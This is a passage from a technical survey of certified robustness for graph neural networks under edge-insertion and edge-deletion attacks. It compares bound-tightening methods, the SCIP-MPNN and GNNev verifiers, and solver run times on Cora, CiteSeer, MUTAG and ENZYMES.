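Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate covers node classification under edge deletions. They assume that an attacker may already have inserted edges into the observed graph, at most $q$ per node and $Q$ in total. The clean graph is unknown, but deleting the right edges would recover it. If no permitted set of deletions changes the prediction, the clean graph must give the same prediction as the observed one. So a deletion-only certificate is also useful against an attacker who can only add edges, provided that the user applies it to the graph after the attack.

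The method drops the 0/1 edge variables and treats the weights $\hat A_{u,v}$ as continuous unknowns. It then derives constraints that the budgets impose on single weights, on rows of the matrix and on the matrix as a whole. Deletions can't increase a degree, for instance, so each existing edge satisfies

$$0\;\le\;\hat A_{u,v}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1-q)(d_v+1-q)}},$$

with the degrees taken from the observed graph. Take an edge between nodes of degree 4 and 2, with $q=1$. Its true weight can be 0 if the attacker deletes it, or 0.258, 0.289, 0.316 or 0.354, depending on which end loses another edge. The single-weight constraint permits everything from 0 to 0.354. An exact program could instead select from the list with 0/1 variables, but the list has up to $(q+1)^2+1$ entries per edge, or 37 for a local budget of 5.

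Zügner and Günnemann replace each ReLU with a linear relaxation, but the second layer still multiplies the weights by hidden values that depend on the same weights. Relaxing these products directly gives loose bounds, so they rewrite the problem as a jointly constrained bilinear program, which minimises a sum of products $x_k z_k$ where shared constraints tie the $x$ and $z$ variables together.

They solve it by a form of branch and bound that splits the ranges of continuous variables and solves a linear program for each piece. The standard linear relaxation of a product can be wrong by up to a quarter of the product of the two variables' ranges. Fixing a 0/1 variable removes the error in its products, but halving a continuous variable's range only halves this maximum error, so the search may need infinitely many steps to reach the exact minimum. Only the sign of the minimum matters, so the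 search stops when the lower bound rises above zero or the upper bound falls below zero.

A negative upper bound doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the solution may use weights that no real graph produces or values that no ReLU could output. The method is therefore an incomplete verifier, even though branch and bound can solve the relaxed problem to any precision.

On the citation graph Cora-ML, about 80% of the runs ended within 50 iterations. Zügner and Günnemann report up to twice as many certified nodes as with a standard linear relaxation. They tested local and global budgets of (1, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 10). Hojny and colleagues also use the last pair. A single edge was enough to change the prediction for up to 11% of the nodes. Adversarial training did not seem to improve the share of certified nodes. Only Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 training method, designed for attacks on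 features, improved it consistently on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to unequal deletion costs without any new derivation.

### Row by row for graph classification

For graph classification, Jin, Shi and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (2020), found a different simplification. They divide by the receiving node's degree plus one, which they say makes no significant difference to performance, and they mainly consider networks with a single convolution layer. The margin over a rival class $c$ is then

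$$F(A)=\sum_i \alpha_i\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\hat a_i X W}{\hat a_i \mathbf 1}\right)(U_y-U_c).$$

Here $\hat a_i$ is row $i$ of the adjacency matrix with the node itself included, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and $\phi$ is the activation function. $W$ holds the layer's weights, $U_y$ and $U_c$ are the output weights of the certified class and the rival class, and $\alpha_i$ is node $i$'s share in the pooling. Each term depends on just one row of the matrix, so the verifier can evaluate degree normalisation row by row.

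If the attacker may change each direction of an edge separately, this gives an exact answer. The algorithm computes the lowest value of each row's term for every permitted number of changes in that row, then uses dynamic programming to divide the global budget among the rows. Suppose one row's term is 3, 1 or 0.5 after zero, one or two changes, another row's term is 2, 1.5 or −1, and the budget is two. The total is 2.5 if both changes go to the first row or one goes to each, and 2, the worst case, if both go to the second row. An attacker who always took the best single change would start with the first row and only reach 2.5.

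With a linear activation, sorting is enough to fill in the table for each row. With ReLU, the basic method tries every combination of changes. A graph of 33 nodes with three changes per row has 4,960 combinations for each node, but the number grows quickly with the local budget.

Undirected graphs are harder because each edge appears in two rows, and the worst case for one row may delete an edge that the worst case for the other row keeps. Jin and colleagues use Lagrangian duality, adding a penalty or reward $\lambda_{u,v}(A_{u,v}-A_{v,u})$ for every pair of nodes. This term is zero on a symmetric graph, so it doesn't change the margin of any real attack, and the rows can still be optimised separately. The minimum over all matrices, symmetric or not, is a valid lower bound for any choice of the $\lambda$ values. The algorithm adjusts these values to raise the bound, but it may stay below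 the true minimum.

Their alternative replaces each row's term with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it on the permitted rows. The envelope agrees with the original at every real graph, is easier to minimise over the points in between, and avoids the slow enumeration for ReLU. Each step of the minimisation searches for the permitted graph that minimises a linear approximation. This step is NP-hard when both budgets and symmetry are enforced. A greedy method that considers edges in order of gain and takes each one that still fits the budgets achieves at least half of the best possible gain. The certificate therefore uses twice the greedy gain as its bound, which keeps it valid but can make it loose. Optimising over a slightly larger set of matrices is easier and avoids the factor of two, and in their experiments it gave nearly the same minimum.

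The factor of one half applies to that step and does not limit how far the certificate can fall below the true worst-case margin, a gap Jin and colleagues describe as hard to quantify. They check this gap empirically with an attack algorithm. If the attack's margin is close to the certified lower bound, both are close to the true worst-case margin. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), this was often the case.

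The decomposition requires a single convolution layer. With two layers, a node's term also depends on its neighbours' rows, so we can't simply divide the budget among the rows. Jin and colleagues describe an extension to more layers but argue that graph classification rarely needs it, because the network already has trainable output weights after the convolution.

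## Computing bounds on the network's variables

The big-M constraints for products and ReLUs contain bounds on the network's variables. If these bounds are too narrow, they exclude values that the network produces on some permitted graph, so the program can miss an attack and the verifier can wrongly report "robust". Overly wide bounds keep the program correct but can slow the solver by loosening the LP relaxation, as Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues point out in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023).

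For a ReLU, the effect of wide bounds is easy to calculate. Suppose the input $y$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. At $y=0$ the ReLU outputs 0, but in the relaxation the two constraints that limit the output $x$ from above become $x\le -l(1-\sigma)$ and $x\le u\sigma$. They leave the most room at $\sigma=-l/(u-l)$, where $x$ can rise to

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

With bounds of −2 and 2, the relaxation lets the ReLU's output reach 1 when the input is 0, as in the earlier example, although the true output is 0. Bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 would be just as correct for the same ReLU, but they let the output reach 500 at that input. The relaxation also overshoots at other inputs between the bounds, but by less.

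### Basic bounds

The verifier computes its initial bounds in one pass from the first layer to the last. It starts from the input features and computes the intervals for each layer's values from the intervals of the previous layer.

Consider one entry of node $v$'s vector before ReLU. A neighbour $u$ contributes a weighted sum of its features, and the smallest value this can take is

$$\underline{c}_u=\sum_f\big(\max\{w_f,0\}\,\underline{x}_{u,f}+\min\{w_f,0\}\,\overline{x}_{u,f}\big).$$

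Positive weights multiply the lower bound of a feature and negative weights multiply the upper bound. Swapping the two gives the largest contribution, $\overline{c}_u$.

Basic bounds ignore the budgets and let every edge be present or absent. A node then counts towards the lower bound only if it can make the sum smaller:

$$\underline{y}_v=b_v+\sum_u\min\{0,\underline{c}_u\},\qquad \overline{y}_v=b_v+\sum_u\max\{0,\overline{c}_u\}.$$

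Hojny and colleagues omit the constant $b_v$ from their lower bound, which must be a mistake. If $b_v=-4$ and no contribution can be negative, their formula gives 0, but the sum is −4 when all edges are absent. A program with that bound would exclude some possible graphs. The node's own term can be placed outside the minimum with $b_v$, because no attack removes that term.

For example, a node $v$ has weight 1, constant 0 and a local budget of 1, and we ignore its own term. Its neighbours $a$ and $b$ have values in [1, 2] and [−1, 3]. Nodes $c$ and $d$, which the attacker may connect to $v$, have values in [−2, 1] and [−4, −1]. The basic lower bound is 0 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −7, and the upper bound is 2 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 6. To reach −7, the attacker would have to delete $a$ and add both $c$ and $d$, but the budget allows only one of these three changes.

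### Static bounds

Static bounds start from the original neighbourhood $\mathcal N(v)$ and apply only as many changes as the local budget allows. Deleting a neighbour takes its contribution out of the sum, and adding a node puts one in, so a change to the edge between $u$ and $v$ shifts the lower bound by

$$\Delta_u=\begin{cases}-\underline{c}_u & \text{if } u \text{ is a neighbour of } v,\\ \underline{c}_u & \text{if it isn't.}\end{cases}$$

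Property 3.2 of Hojny and colleagues then gives the lower bound as

$$\underline{y}_v=b_v+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\underline{c}_u+\min_{|S|\le q_v}\;\sum_{u\in S}\Delta_u,$$

where $S$ is the set of nodes whose edge to $v$ the attacker changes. The proof has two steps. Since the entries of $A$ are never negative, the sum is smallest when every sender's contribution is at its own minimum, whichever edges are present. Once the contributions are constants, each edge change shifts the sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the other changes. The attacker's best choice is therefore the $q_v$ most negative values of $\Delta_u$, or fewer if fewer are negative, and sorting finds them. The upper bound works the same way with $\overline{c}_u$ and the largest positive shifts.

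In the example, the original neighbours give a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0. Deleting $a$ shifts it by −1, deleting $b$ by +1, adding $c$ by −2 and adding $d$ by −4. The attacker can make one change, so the lower bound is −4. Only adding $c$ raises the upper bound, from 5 to 6. The static interval is [−4, 6] instead of [−7, 6]. Hojny and colleagues computed either kind of bound for a whole instance in about 0.005 seconds.

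The order of operations affects how tight the bounds are. Hojny and colleagues first weight the features of each sender and then choose the edges to change, so one choice of edges applies to all features. GNNev, as Liu and colleagues describe it, bounds the aggregate of each feature separately and applies the weights afterwards. Suppose $v$ has two neighbours with features (3, 0) and (0, 3), both weights are 1, and the attacker may delete one edge. Any single deletion leaves a weighted sum of 3. Bounding the features separately allows the first feature to lose the first neighbour while the second feature loses the second, so the lower bound drops to 0. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* proves that weighting first never gives worse bounds for sums without a budget, and the same reasoning holds with a budget.

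Liu and colleagues also restate the static formula in a looser form. The printed formula starts from a sum that includes a neighbour's lower bound, then subtracts that neighbour's upper bound if the attacker deletes it. If a node's only neighbour has a value between 2 and 3 and the attacker deletes it, the sum is 0, but the formula gives a lower bound of −1. This bound is still valid, so it can't cause a false certificate. GNNev's code may differ from the printed formula. The version by Hojny and colleagues is the better one to reimplement.

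### Changes that the budgets forbid

Hojny and colleagues state that their formula is equivalent to minimising the sum over all graphs in $\mathcal P_1(A^*)$, the permitted set for undirected graphs. Their proof in Appendix A uses only the fact that the attacker can change at most $q_v$ edges at $v$. But $\mathcal P_1$ has two further restrictions. Changing the edge between $u$ and $v$ also uses one unit of $u$'s local budget, and the total number of changes can't exceed $Q$. The static formula includes neither restriction, and the paper doesn't discuss this omission.

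The bound is still valid, because the formula minimises over every change the attacker can make, but it may not be the tightest, because the formula also allows some changes the attacker can't make. If node $d$ in the example has a local budget of zero, the attacker can't connect it to $v$, and the lowest possible sum is −2, not −4. Restricting $S$ to at most $\min\{q_v,Q\}$ nodes, all with $q_u\ge1$, corrects the formula. Every such $S$ is a permitted attack on its own, so the corrected formula gives the exact minimum for the given intervals.

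Budgets of zero are common in graph classification when the local attack strength $s$ is small. In the earlier seven-node graph with $s=2$, the uncorrected formula includes six possible changes at node $a$, although only the edges $ab$ and $ac$ can change. The global budget matters when it is very small. With $s=4$, the atom with the most neighbours has a local budget of 4 even if $Q=1$, so the formula may apply four changes when the attacker can make only one. On Cora and CiteSeer, neither restriction makes a difference, because a directed edge uses only the budget of the node it points to and $Q=10$ exceeds the local budget of 5.

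### Aggressive bounds

During branch and bound, the solver fixes edge variables one after another, and each decision leaves the attacker fewer options. Aggressive bounds repeat the static calculation in every branch, using the current neighbourhood and whatever budget remains. Let $V_0$ be the nodes whose edge to $v$ the solver has fixed as absent, and $V_1$ those whose edge it has fixed as present. Property 3.4 gives

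$$\underline{y}_v=b_v+\sum_{u\in(\mathcal N(v)\setminus V_0)\cup V_1}\underline{c}_u+\min_{\substack{S\subseteq V\setminus(V_0\cup V_1)\\ |S|\le q'_v}}\;\sum_{u\in S}\Delta_u .$$

The first sum covers the current neighbours, and $S$ can contain only nodes whose edge to $v$ is still undecided. Write $e(u)$ for the number of edges at node $u$ that the solver has already deleted or added. The remaining budget at $v$ is then

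$$q'_v=\min\Big\{\,q_v-e(v),\;\; Q-\tfrac12\sum_{u\in V}e(u)\Big\}.$$

The factor ½ is for undirected graphs, where each edge change is counted at both endpoints. Keeping it for a directed graph would overstate the remaining budget, so the bounds would be valid but looser.

Fixing an edge at its original value uses no budget but can still tighten the bounds, because it rules out a possible change. In the example, suppose the solver first fixes $d$ as absent. The most harmful change left is adding $c$, so the lower bound rises to −2. If the solver then deletes $a$, the budget is used up, $b$ is the only neighbour, and the sum lies between −1 and 3. The last column of the table applies the ReLU formula to each interval.

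| Stage | Budget left at $v$ | Bounds on $y$ | Highest relaxed output at $y=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic bounds | ignored | [−7, 6] | 3.23 |
| static bounds | 1 | [−4, 6] | 2.40 |
| $d$ fixed as absent | 1 | [−2, 6] | 1.50 |
| $a$ also deleted | 0 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 |

Decisions elsewhere in the graph can also tighten the bounds at $v$. If $Q=2$ and the solver has already changed two edges far from $v$, no budget remains at $v$. Node $v$ then keeps both neighbours, so the sum lies in [0, 5] and the ReLU is always active in this branch.

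Hojny and colleagues state in their slides that aggressive and static bounds are equal before the first branching. Under the printed formulas, this holds only if $q_v\le Q$, because the remaining budget depends on $Q$ but the static formula doesn't.

Bounds from one branch can be wrong in another. For example, the interval [−1, 3] excludes a sum of 5, which is possible on the original graph. SCIP-MPNN therefore adds the new bounds as local cutting planes, which are linear constraints that apply only to one branch and the branches below it. It collects the edges fixed so far, recomputes the bounds layer by layer and rewrites the product and ReLU constraints with the new bounds. It then adds only the constraints that the current solution of the relaxation violates, since adding all of them would be correct but inefficient. Gurobi doesn't support local cutting planes, so Hojny and colleagues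 tested aggressive bounds only with SCIP.

The RobLight verifier, which searches over edges without a mixed-integer solver, uses the local budgets more fully. When a node has used up its budget, all its undecided edges must keep their original values. In an undirected graph, this also settles those edges for the nodes at the other end, which captures some of what the static formula misses. After deciding one edge, RobLight recomputes the bounds in layer $l$ only at nodes within $l-1$ steps of that edge. However, *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* notes that bounds that use the budget don't guarantee a shorter run, because sorting the possible changes takes extra time at every step.

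### Why the intervals widen with depth

With sum aggregation, as with mean aggregation, the intervals widen from layer to layer. The table gives the average widths before ReLU that Liu and colleagues measured on Cora and Yelp, again allowing one deletion.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, with the budget | 0.58 | 7.46 | 91.94 |
| Cora, without the budget | 0.67 | 9.29 | 104.66 |
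| Yelp, with the budget | 1.80 | 28.76 | 711.55 |
| Yelp, without the budget | 11.16 | 391.38 | 7,880.43 |

On Cora, each further layer widens the average interval about twelvefold, and taking the budget into account narrows it by only 12% to 20%. On Yelp, taking the budget into account narrows the third-layer interval by a factor of eleven. The difference probably comes from the number of neighbours. With a budget of one deletion, a node with two neighbours can already lose half of them, so ignoring the budget adds little, whereas a node with twenty could then lose all twenty instead of one. Even with the budget, the intervals on Yelp and Amazon are much wider than on Cora, which Liu and colleagues blame for GNNev's weaker performance with sum aggregation on those two datasets.

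Ordinary ReLU networks have the same problem. Interval arithmetic ignores how neurons depend on each other, so the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth, as Plate, Hahn and colleagues explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025). Suppose two hidden values both equal $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns [−1, 1]. The layer after that multiplies this excess width by its own weights and adds it to the widths of all its other inputs.

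In a graph neural network, edge changes also widen the bounds, because the static formula allows the full budget to be used again at every node and in every layer. Suppose a target in a directed graph has two neighbours, both with the value 5, and deleting an edge into either neighbour would lower that neighbour's value to 3. All weights are 1, the target's own value is 0, and the attacker can delete only one edge. The best attack deletes one of the target's own incoming edges, which leaves a sum of 5. Deleting an edge into a neighbour would leave 3 + 5 = 8. But the static lower bound is 3, because it assumes that the target loses one neighbour and that the other neighbour also loses an edge, which would take two deletions. The third layer starts from intervals that already include such impossible combinations and adds new ones.

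Aggressive bounds remove this excess as the search proceeds. In a purely structural attack, only the edges are unknown, so once the solver has fixed every edge, each interval shrinks to the single value that the network computes.

### Bounds from linear programs

Optimisation-based bound tightening takes the dependencies into account from the start. For each variable, the verifier replaces the program's objective with that variable, drops the whole-number requirements, and solves the problem twice, once to minimise the variable and once to maximise it. The bounds are valid because the relaxation contains every permitted graph. They are usually tighter than static bounds because all layers share the same edge variables and a single global budget. The method needs two linear programs per neuron, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*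 (2026) describes it as scaling badly with deep and large networks. The scaling is worse for a graph neural network because every node of the graph has its own copy of each neuron.

Hojny and colleagues tried the method on the 44 robust MUTAG instances with $s=2$, where an instance is a molecule together with a global budget. Computing the bounds took an average of 6,045 seconds (about an hour and 40 minutes) per instance, at 3.57 seconds per linear program. This implies about 1,700 linear programs per instance, which is consistent with solving two for each of an atom's 16 values in each of three layers, for a molecule of roughly 18 atoms. Solving the verification problem then took 331.6 seconds, about five seconds less than the 336.4 seconds it took with static bounds.

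On average, the static intervals were 7% wider than the optimised ones in the first layer, 22% wider in the second and 57% wider in the third. This improvement may have helped so little partly because a bound derived from a relaxation excludes nothing that the same relaxation allowed. It makes a difference only once the verifier uses it as a new coefficient in the big-M constraints. The test was also small, with only one dataset. Hojny and colleagues left out non-robust instances because of the computation required and because they had seen tighter bounds slow down the search for an attack.

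Badilla and colleagues also got mixed results for ordinary networks. They trained 96 classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed bounds with a crude layer-by-layer formula, with linear programs, and with mixed-integer programs that had up to an hour per bound. The linear programs gave bounds close to those of the mixed-integer programs, although in the worst case a bound was twice as large, and the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. When they used the bounds for verification, the mixed-integer ones led to the most proven optima, but the linear-programming ones did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum and took much less time to compute. On the shallower networks, the crude formula worked about as well as either. Badilla and colleagues suggest using the formula in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and mixed-integer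 programs in the deepest ones. The networks in SCIP-MPNN's experiments have only two or three message-passing layers, so it isn't surprising that quickly computed bounds do well there.

Verifiers for ordinary networks can also use methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which require an intermediate amount of computation. These methods bound each neuron by linear functions of earlier values instead of by two constants, which preserves some of the dependencies without solving any linear programs. Hojny and colleagues consider them difficult to adapt to structural attacks. The methods rely on the step from one layer to the next being linear, but when edges are unknown, that step multiplies one unknown by another.

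The 7% difference in the first layer is also evidence that the static formula doesn't always give the tightest bounds. The input features are constants, so the first layer's sums are linear in the edge variables, and with whole-number budgets a linear program finds their exact range. If the static bounds were exact too, the difference would be zero. The formula most likely falls short because it ignores $Q$ and the local budgets at the other ends of the edges. Correcting this would give exact first-layer bounds without solving any linear programs.

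## Solving the program and checking the verdict

A verifier needs only the sign of the smallest margin, so it can interrupt the solver before the search is complete.

### When the solver can stop

Hojny and colleagues stop the solver as soon as it finds a negative margin, in which case the verdict is non-robust, or the dual bound becomes positive, in which case it is robust. If neither happens within two hours for a graph or 30 minutes for a node, the verdict is a time-out.

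When the solver stops early, the margin or dual bound is a poor measure of how robust the prediction is. The solver may stop at a dual bound of 0.02 when the true minimum is 3, or at an attack that is neither the most damaging nor the smallest. A user who wants the worst margin has to let the solver finish, and one who wants the smallest attack has to lower the global budget until the verdict changes.

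To prove robustness, the solver must raise the dual bound above zero in every branch, and tight relaxations speed this up. Finding an attack takes only one allowed perturbation that changes the prediction. Solvers look for one with heuristics, such as rounding the relaxed solution to whole numbers, and a tighter relaxation doesn't necessarily make these heuristics work better.

GNNev's program has no margin to minimise, so the solver stops at the first solution or once it has proved that none exists.

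### Local cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any valid whole-number solution. Most cutting planes hold for the whole program, but the local ones that SCIP-MPNN uses for its aggressive bounds each hold in only one part of the search.

In an example by Hojny and colleagues, the static bounds put the value $x$ of node 0 between −4 and 9. In the branch where the solver has deleted the edge from node 1, the interval shrinks to [−3, 6]. The constraint $x\le 6$ is valid in that branch, but in other branches it could exclude permitted graphs on which $x$ is 8.

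Gurobi has no local cutting planes, but in principle one could rewrite the constraint so that it holds everywhere:

$$x\le 6+3A_{1,0}.$$

The bound is 6, the tighter value, if the edge is absent, and 9, the static value, if it is present. With several fixed edges, the bound would add 3 for each edge that differs from its value in the branch. This would be as tight as the local version inside the branch, but a long search could add thousands of such constraints to the program. The verifier would also need to track which edges Gurobi has fixed at each point.

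Local cutting planes can slow the solver even when they are correct. On Cora, SCIP needed an average of 0.10 seconds per node with basic bounds, 0.17 with static bounds and 0.46 with aggressive bounds. On CiteSeer, the times were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.31 seconds. Hojny and colleagues explain that the extra constraints can hinder the heuristics that look for an attack and make SCIP solve more and harder linear programs to reach a proof.

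### Adding one layer at a time

GNNev reduces the work in a different way, by postponing most of the network. It first computes bounds for all layers, from the input to the output. It then builds the program in the opposite direction:

1. Start with the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class, and add the constraints of the last layer. The values that enter this layer can lie anywhere within their bounds.
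2. Ask the solver for a solution. If none exists, return "robust".
3. If there is a solution, add the constraints of the layer before and ask again.
4. If there is still a solution once the program contains every layer, return "non-robust".

For example, suppose a two-layer network faces an attacker who may delete one edge. The target has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and its margin is the sum of their hidden values minus 1.5. The lower bounds on these values are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and $b$'s value on the original graph is 2. With only the last layer in the program, the solver can delete the edge from $a$ and set $b$'s value to 1, for a margin of −0.5. The solver then adds the first layer, where $b$'s value can be 1 only if the attacker deletes an edge into $b$. The attacker has already used the one allowed deletion, so $b$'s value stays at 2 and the margin is 0.5. The other possible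 deletions also leave the margin positive, so the second program has no solution and the prediction is robust. If the constant were −0.5 instead of −1.5, the first program would have been enough to prove robustness.

The method stays exact because every partial program is a relaxation of the full one. A real attack satisfies all the constraints and therefore any subset of them, so GNNev can't return "robust" early if an attack exists. It returns "non-robust" only when the program is complete, so the solution describes the whole network. Liu and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2. The solver can also keep cutting planes from earlier rounds, because later rounds only add constraints. However, the early rounds represent the missing layers only by their bounds, so an incorrect bound can produce a false certificate before most of the network has been added to the program.

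In node classification, the first program involves only the edges into the target, and each round extends it by one step. In graph classification, every node contributes to the last layer, so the first program must include all the nodes and the method can postpone only layers. Liu and colleagues say this is why MUTAG and ENZYMES are harder for GNNev.

They measured the effect by comparing GNNev with a version that solves the full program at once, with up to two deletions.

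| Average time per node | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, layer by layer | 7.8 s | 19.8 s | 32.1 s |
| Cora, all at once | 9.2 s | 20.6 s | 34.9 s |
| CiteSeer, layer by layer | 10.1 s | 28.5 s | 15.2 s |
| CiteSeer, all at once | 13.4 s | 29.8 s | 17.4 s |

The saving ranges from 4% to 24%, which is useful but modest. The layer-by-layer version is faster more often on robust nodes than on the others. With mean aggregation on CiteSeer, it was faster on 1,257 of the 1,530 robust nodes but only 502 of the other 1,782. This is expected, because GNNev has to run every round on a non-robust node before it can report the attack. The other nodes still account for about half of the total time saved in that case, so the savings on some of them must have been large.

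### Run times with SCIP and Gurobi

Hojny and colleagues tested each graph at ten global budgets, which gives 6,000 instances for ENZYMES and 1,880 for MUTAG at each local attack strength. The table shows their run times for $s=2$ on the 5,915 ENZYMES instances and 1,589 MUTAG instances they kept after comparing the solvers' answers.

| | SCIP, basic | SCIP, static | SCIP, aggressive | Gurobi, basic | Gurobi, static |
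|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES, average | 606 s | 231 s | 246 s | 86 s | 75 s |
| ENZYMES, shifted geometric mean | 37.8 s | 21.3 s | 21.8 s | 7.6 s | 7.1 s |
| ENZYMES, time-outs | 336 | 84 | 98 | 23 | 20 |
| ENZYMES, robust only, average | 279 s | 83 s | 89 s | 33 s | 23 s |
| MUTAG, average | 680 s | 196 s | 208 s | 35 s | 60 s |
| MUTAG, shifted geometric mean | 189.8 s | 75.2 s | 82.4 s | 4.1 s | 22.4 s |
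| MUTAG, robust only, average | 798 s | 336 s | 238 s | 162 s | 74 s |
| MUTAG, robust only, shifted geometric mean | 202.9 s | 100.9 s | 91.1 s | 12.1 s | 15.0 s |

A few very long runs can dominate an ordinary average. The shifted geometric mean of $n$ run times $t_1,\dots,t_n$ reduces their influence:

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(t_i+10)\Big)^{1/n}-10.$$

If three runs take one second each and a fourth takes two hours, the average is 1,801 seconds, but the shifted geometric mean, with a shift of 10 seconds, is 46. The shift keeps very short runs from having too much influence. Without it, an improvement from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds would count as much as one from two hours to one hour.

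Static bounds cut SCIP's average time on ENZYMES by more than half and let it settle 252 more instances there and 14 more on MUTAG. The true time saving is probably larger, because the time limit cuts off the longest runs. If each time-out counts as two hours, the 336 time-outs with basic bounds account for about 409 seconds of the 606-second average. Static bounds also narrowed the gap between SCIP, which is open-source, and Gurobi, which is commercial. On the robust ENZYMES instances, SCIP took 8.5 times as long as Gurobi with basic bounds and 3.6 times as long with static bounds.

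Static bounds had mixed results for Gurobi. On MUTAG, they raised its average solving time from 35 to 60 seconds. Hojny and colleagues explain that most MUTAG instances are non-robust, so the solver needs to find an attack, and a better dual bound doesn't help it find one. At a global budget of 10%, where no molecule in the comparison is robust, the average rose from 6 to 141 seconds. Their explanation accounts for the lack of a benefit better than for such a large slowdown. Both programs allow the same attacks, so the tighter bounds must have changed how Gurobi searches for them.

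Static bounds slow Gurobi on typical instances but speed it up on difficult ones. On the 44 robust MUTAG instances, they cut the average time from 162 to 74 seconds but raised the shifted geometric mean from 12.1 to 15.0. A few difficult molecules account for the lower average. The three robust instances at a 3% budget went from 1,246 to 508 seconds on average, while the 24 at a 1% budget went from 4.9 to 9.4 seconds. The pattern is clearer over all MUTAG instances at $s=4$, where static bounds raised the shifted geometric mean from 58 to 85 seconds but cut the average from 1,113 to 421 seconds and the number of time-outs from 86 to 7.

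Aggressive bounds aren't consistently faster than static ones. Of the 3,549 robust ENZYMES instances, 412 were at least 10% faster with aggressive bounds, and 512 were significantly faster with static bounds. On MUTAG, aggressive bounds were substantially faster on 19 of the 44 robust instances and reduced the average time by 29%. Because it's hard to predict which will be faster, Hojny and colleagues recommend running both versions in parallel. The user then gets the first answer to arrive, but needs a second processor core.

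The local attack strength matters more than the choice between these two versions. Gurobi with static bounds left 20 ENZYMES instances undecided at $s=2$, 331 at $s=3$ and 611 at $s=4$, about a tenth of those compared. The solving times are for a single thread on a cluster that was running other jobs, so small differences may be noise. They exclude the time to build the program, about 0.036 seconds, which is negligible for ENZYMES but not for a Cora node that takes 0.1 seconds.

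### GNNev compared with SCIP-MPNN

Liu and colleagues compared SCIP-MPNN and GNNev on three-layer networks with sum aggregation and edge deletions. They gave each tool one processor core and 300 seconds per task. For SCIP-MPNN, they ran Gurobi with both basic and static bounds and took the shorter time, which favours SCIP-MPNN because a user wouldn't know in advance which bounds to choose. Each cell shows the number of tasks solved by SCIP-MPNN, then by GNNev.

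| Global budget | Cora (2,708) | CiteSeer (3,312) | MUTAG (188) | ENZYMES (600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,308 / 3,312 | 188 / 188 | 572 / 600 |
| 2 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,312 | 167 / 185 | 491 / 495 |
| 5 | 2,708 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,308 | 106 / 148 | 35 / 152 |
| 10 | 2,706 / 2,708 | 3,307 / 3,308 | 70 / 136 | 20 / 210 |
| 50 | 2,706 / 2,708 | 3,305 / 3,295 | 98 / 136 | 20 / 544 |

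GNNev solved at least as many tasks as SCIP-MPNN in every case except CiteSeer at a budget of 50, where SCIP-MPNN solved ten more. GNNev was also faster on most tasks. At a budget of two, it was faster on 2,650 of the 2,708 Cora nodes. Its lead was smaller on CiteSeer, where at a budget of 50 it was faster on 1,750 nodes and SCIP-MPNN was faster on 1,561.

SCIP-MPNN's average time on Cora stayed between 13.6 and 13.9 seconds at every budget from 1 to 50, while GNNev's rose from 5.1 to about 8 seconds. If SCIP-MPNN had spent most of its time searching, a larger budget should have changed that time. It probably spent most of it on work that doesn't depend on the budget, such as building the program, so GNNev may be faster on Cora more because its encoding is quicker to build than because its search is faster. In Hojny and colleagues' own experiments, SCIP-MPNN needed only a tenth of a second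 per Cora node, but those networks had two layers, and the published times excluded building the program.

On ENZYMES, the hardest budgets are in the middle. GNNev solved 495 tasks at a budget of two, 152 at five and 544 at 50. At a budget of two, there are few combinations to rule out, and at 50, attacks are easy to find. At five, there are too many combinations to rule out quickly and too few successful attacks to find one easily. The reported average times at a budget of five, 255 seconds for SCIP-MPNN and 85 for GNNev, understate this difficulty. They appear to cover only the 170 graphs that at least one tool solved, with each failure counted as 300 seconds, and neither tool solved the other 430.

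### When the solver is wrong

The mathematics guarantees a correct verdict only if the arithmetic is correct. Gurobi, and SCIP in its usual mode, use floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, and treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a tolerance such as $10^{-6}$.

Hojny and colleagues found a bug in Gurobi 10.0.3, which reported several instances as infeasible, meaning that they had no solution, although SCIP had found solutions. This answer is always wrong for SCIP-MPNN's program, because the original graph satisfies every constraint. The same error would be much harder to notice in a program like GNNev's, where "infeasible" is the answer that certifies a prediction as robust. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug, and Liu and colleagues used the later version 11.0.3, which may include the fix.

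There was no time to repeat all the experiments with the corrected solver before publication, so Hojny and colleagues changed the program slightly. They added $10^{-11}$ to the right-hand side of one of the ReLU constraints:

$$x\le y-\underline{y}\,(1-\sigma)+10^{-11}.$$

This only loosens a constraint, so it can't exclude any permitted graph. It stopped the false "infeasible" answers, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated some constraint by more than the tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The added number is 100,000 times smaller than that tolerance, so it probably worked by changing the solver's search path.

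They then reported results only for instances on which all solvers that didn't time out gave consistent answers. At $s=2$ this removed 85 of the 6,000 ENZYMES instances and 291 of the 1,880 MUTAG instances, enough to distort the MUTAG counts. At $s=3$ and $s=4$ it removed only 40 and 36 MUTAG instances. The paper doesn't explain why so many more were removed at $s=2$.

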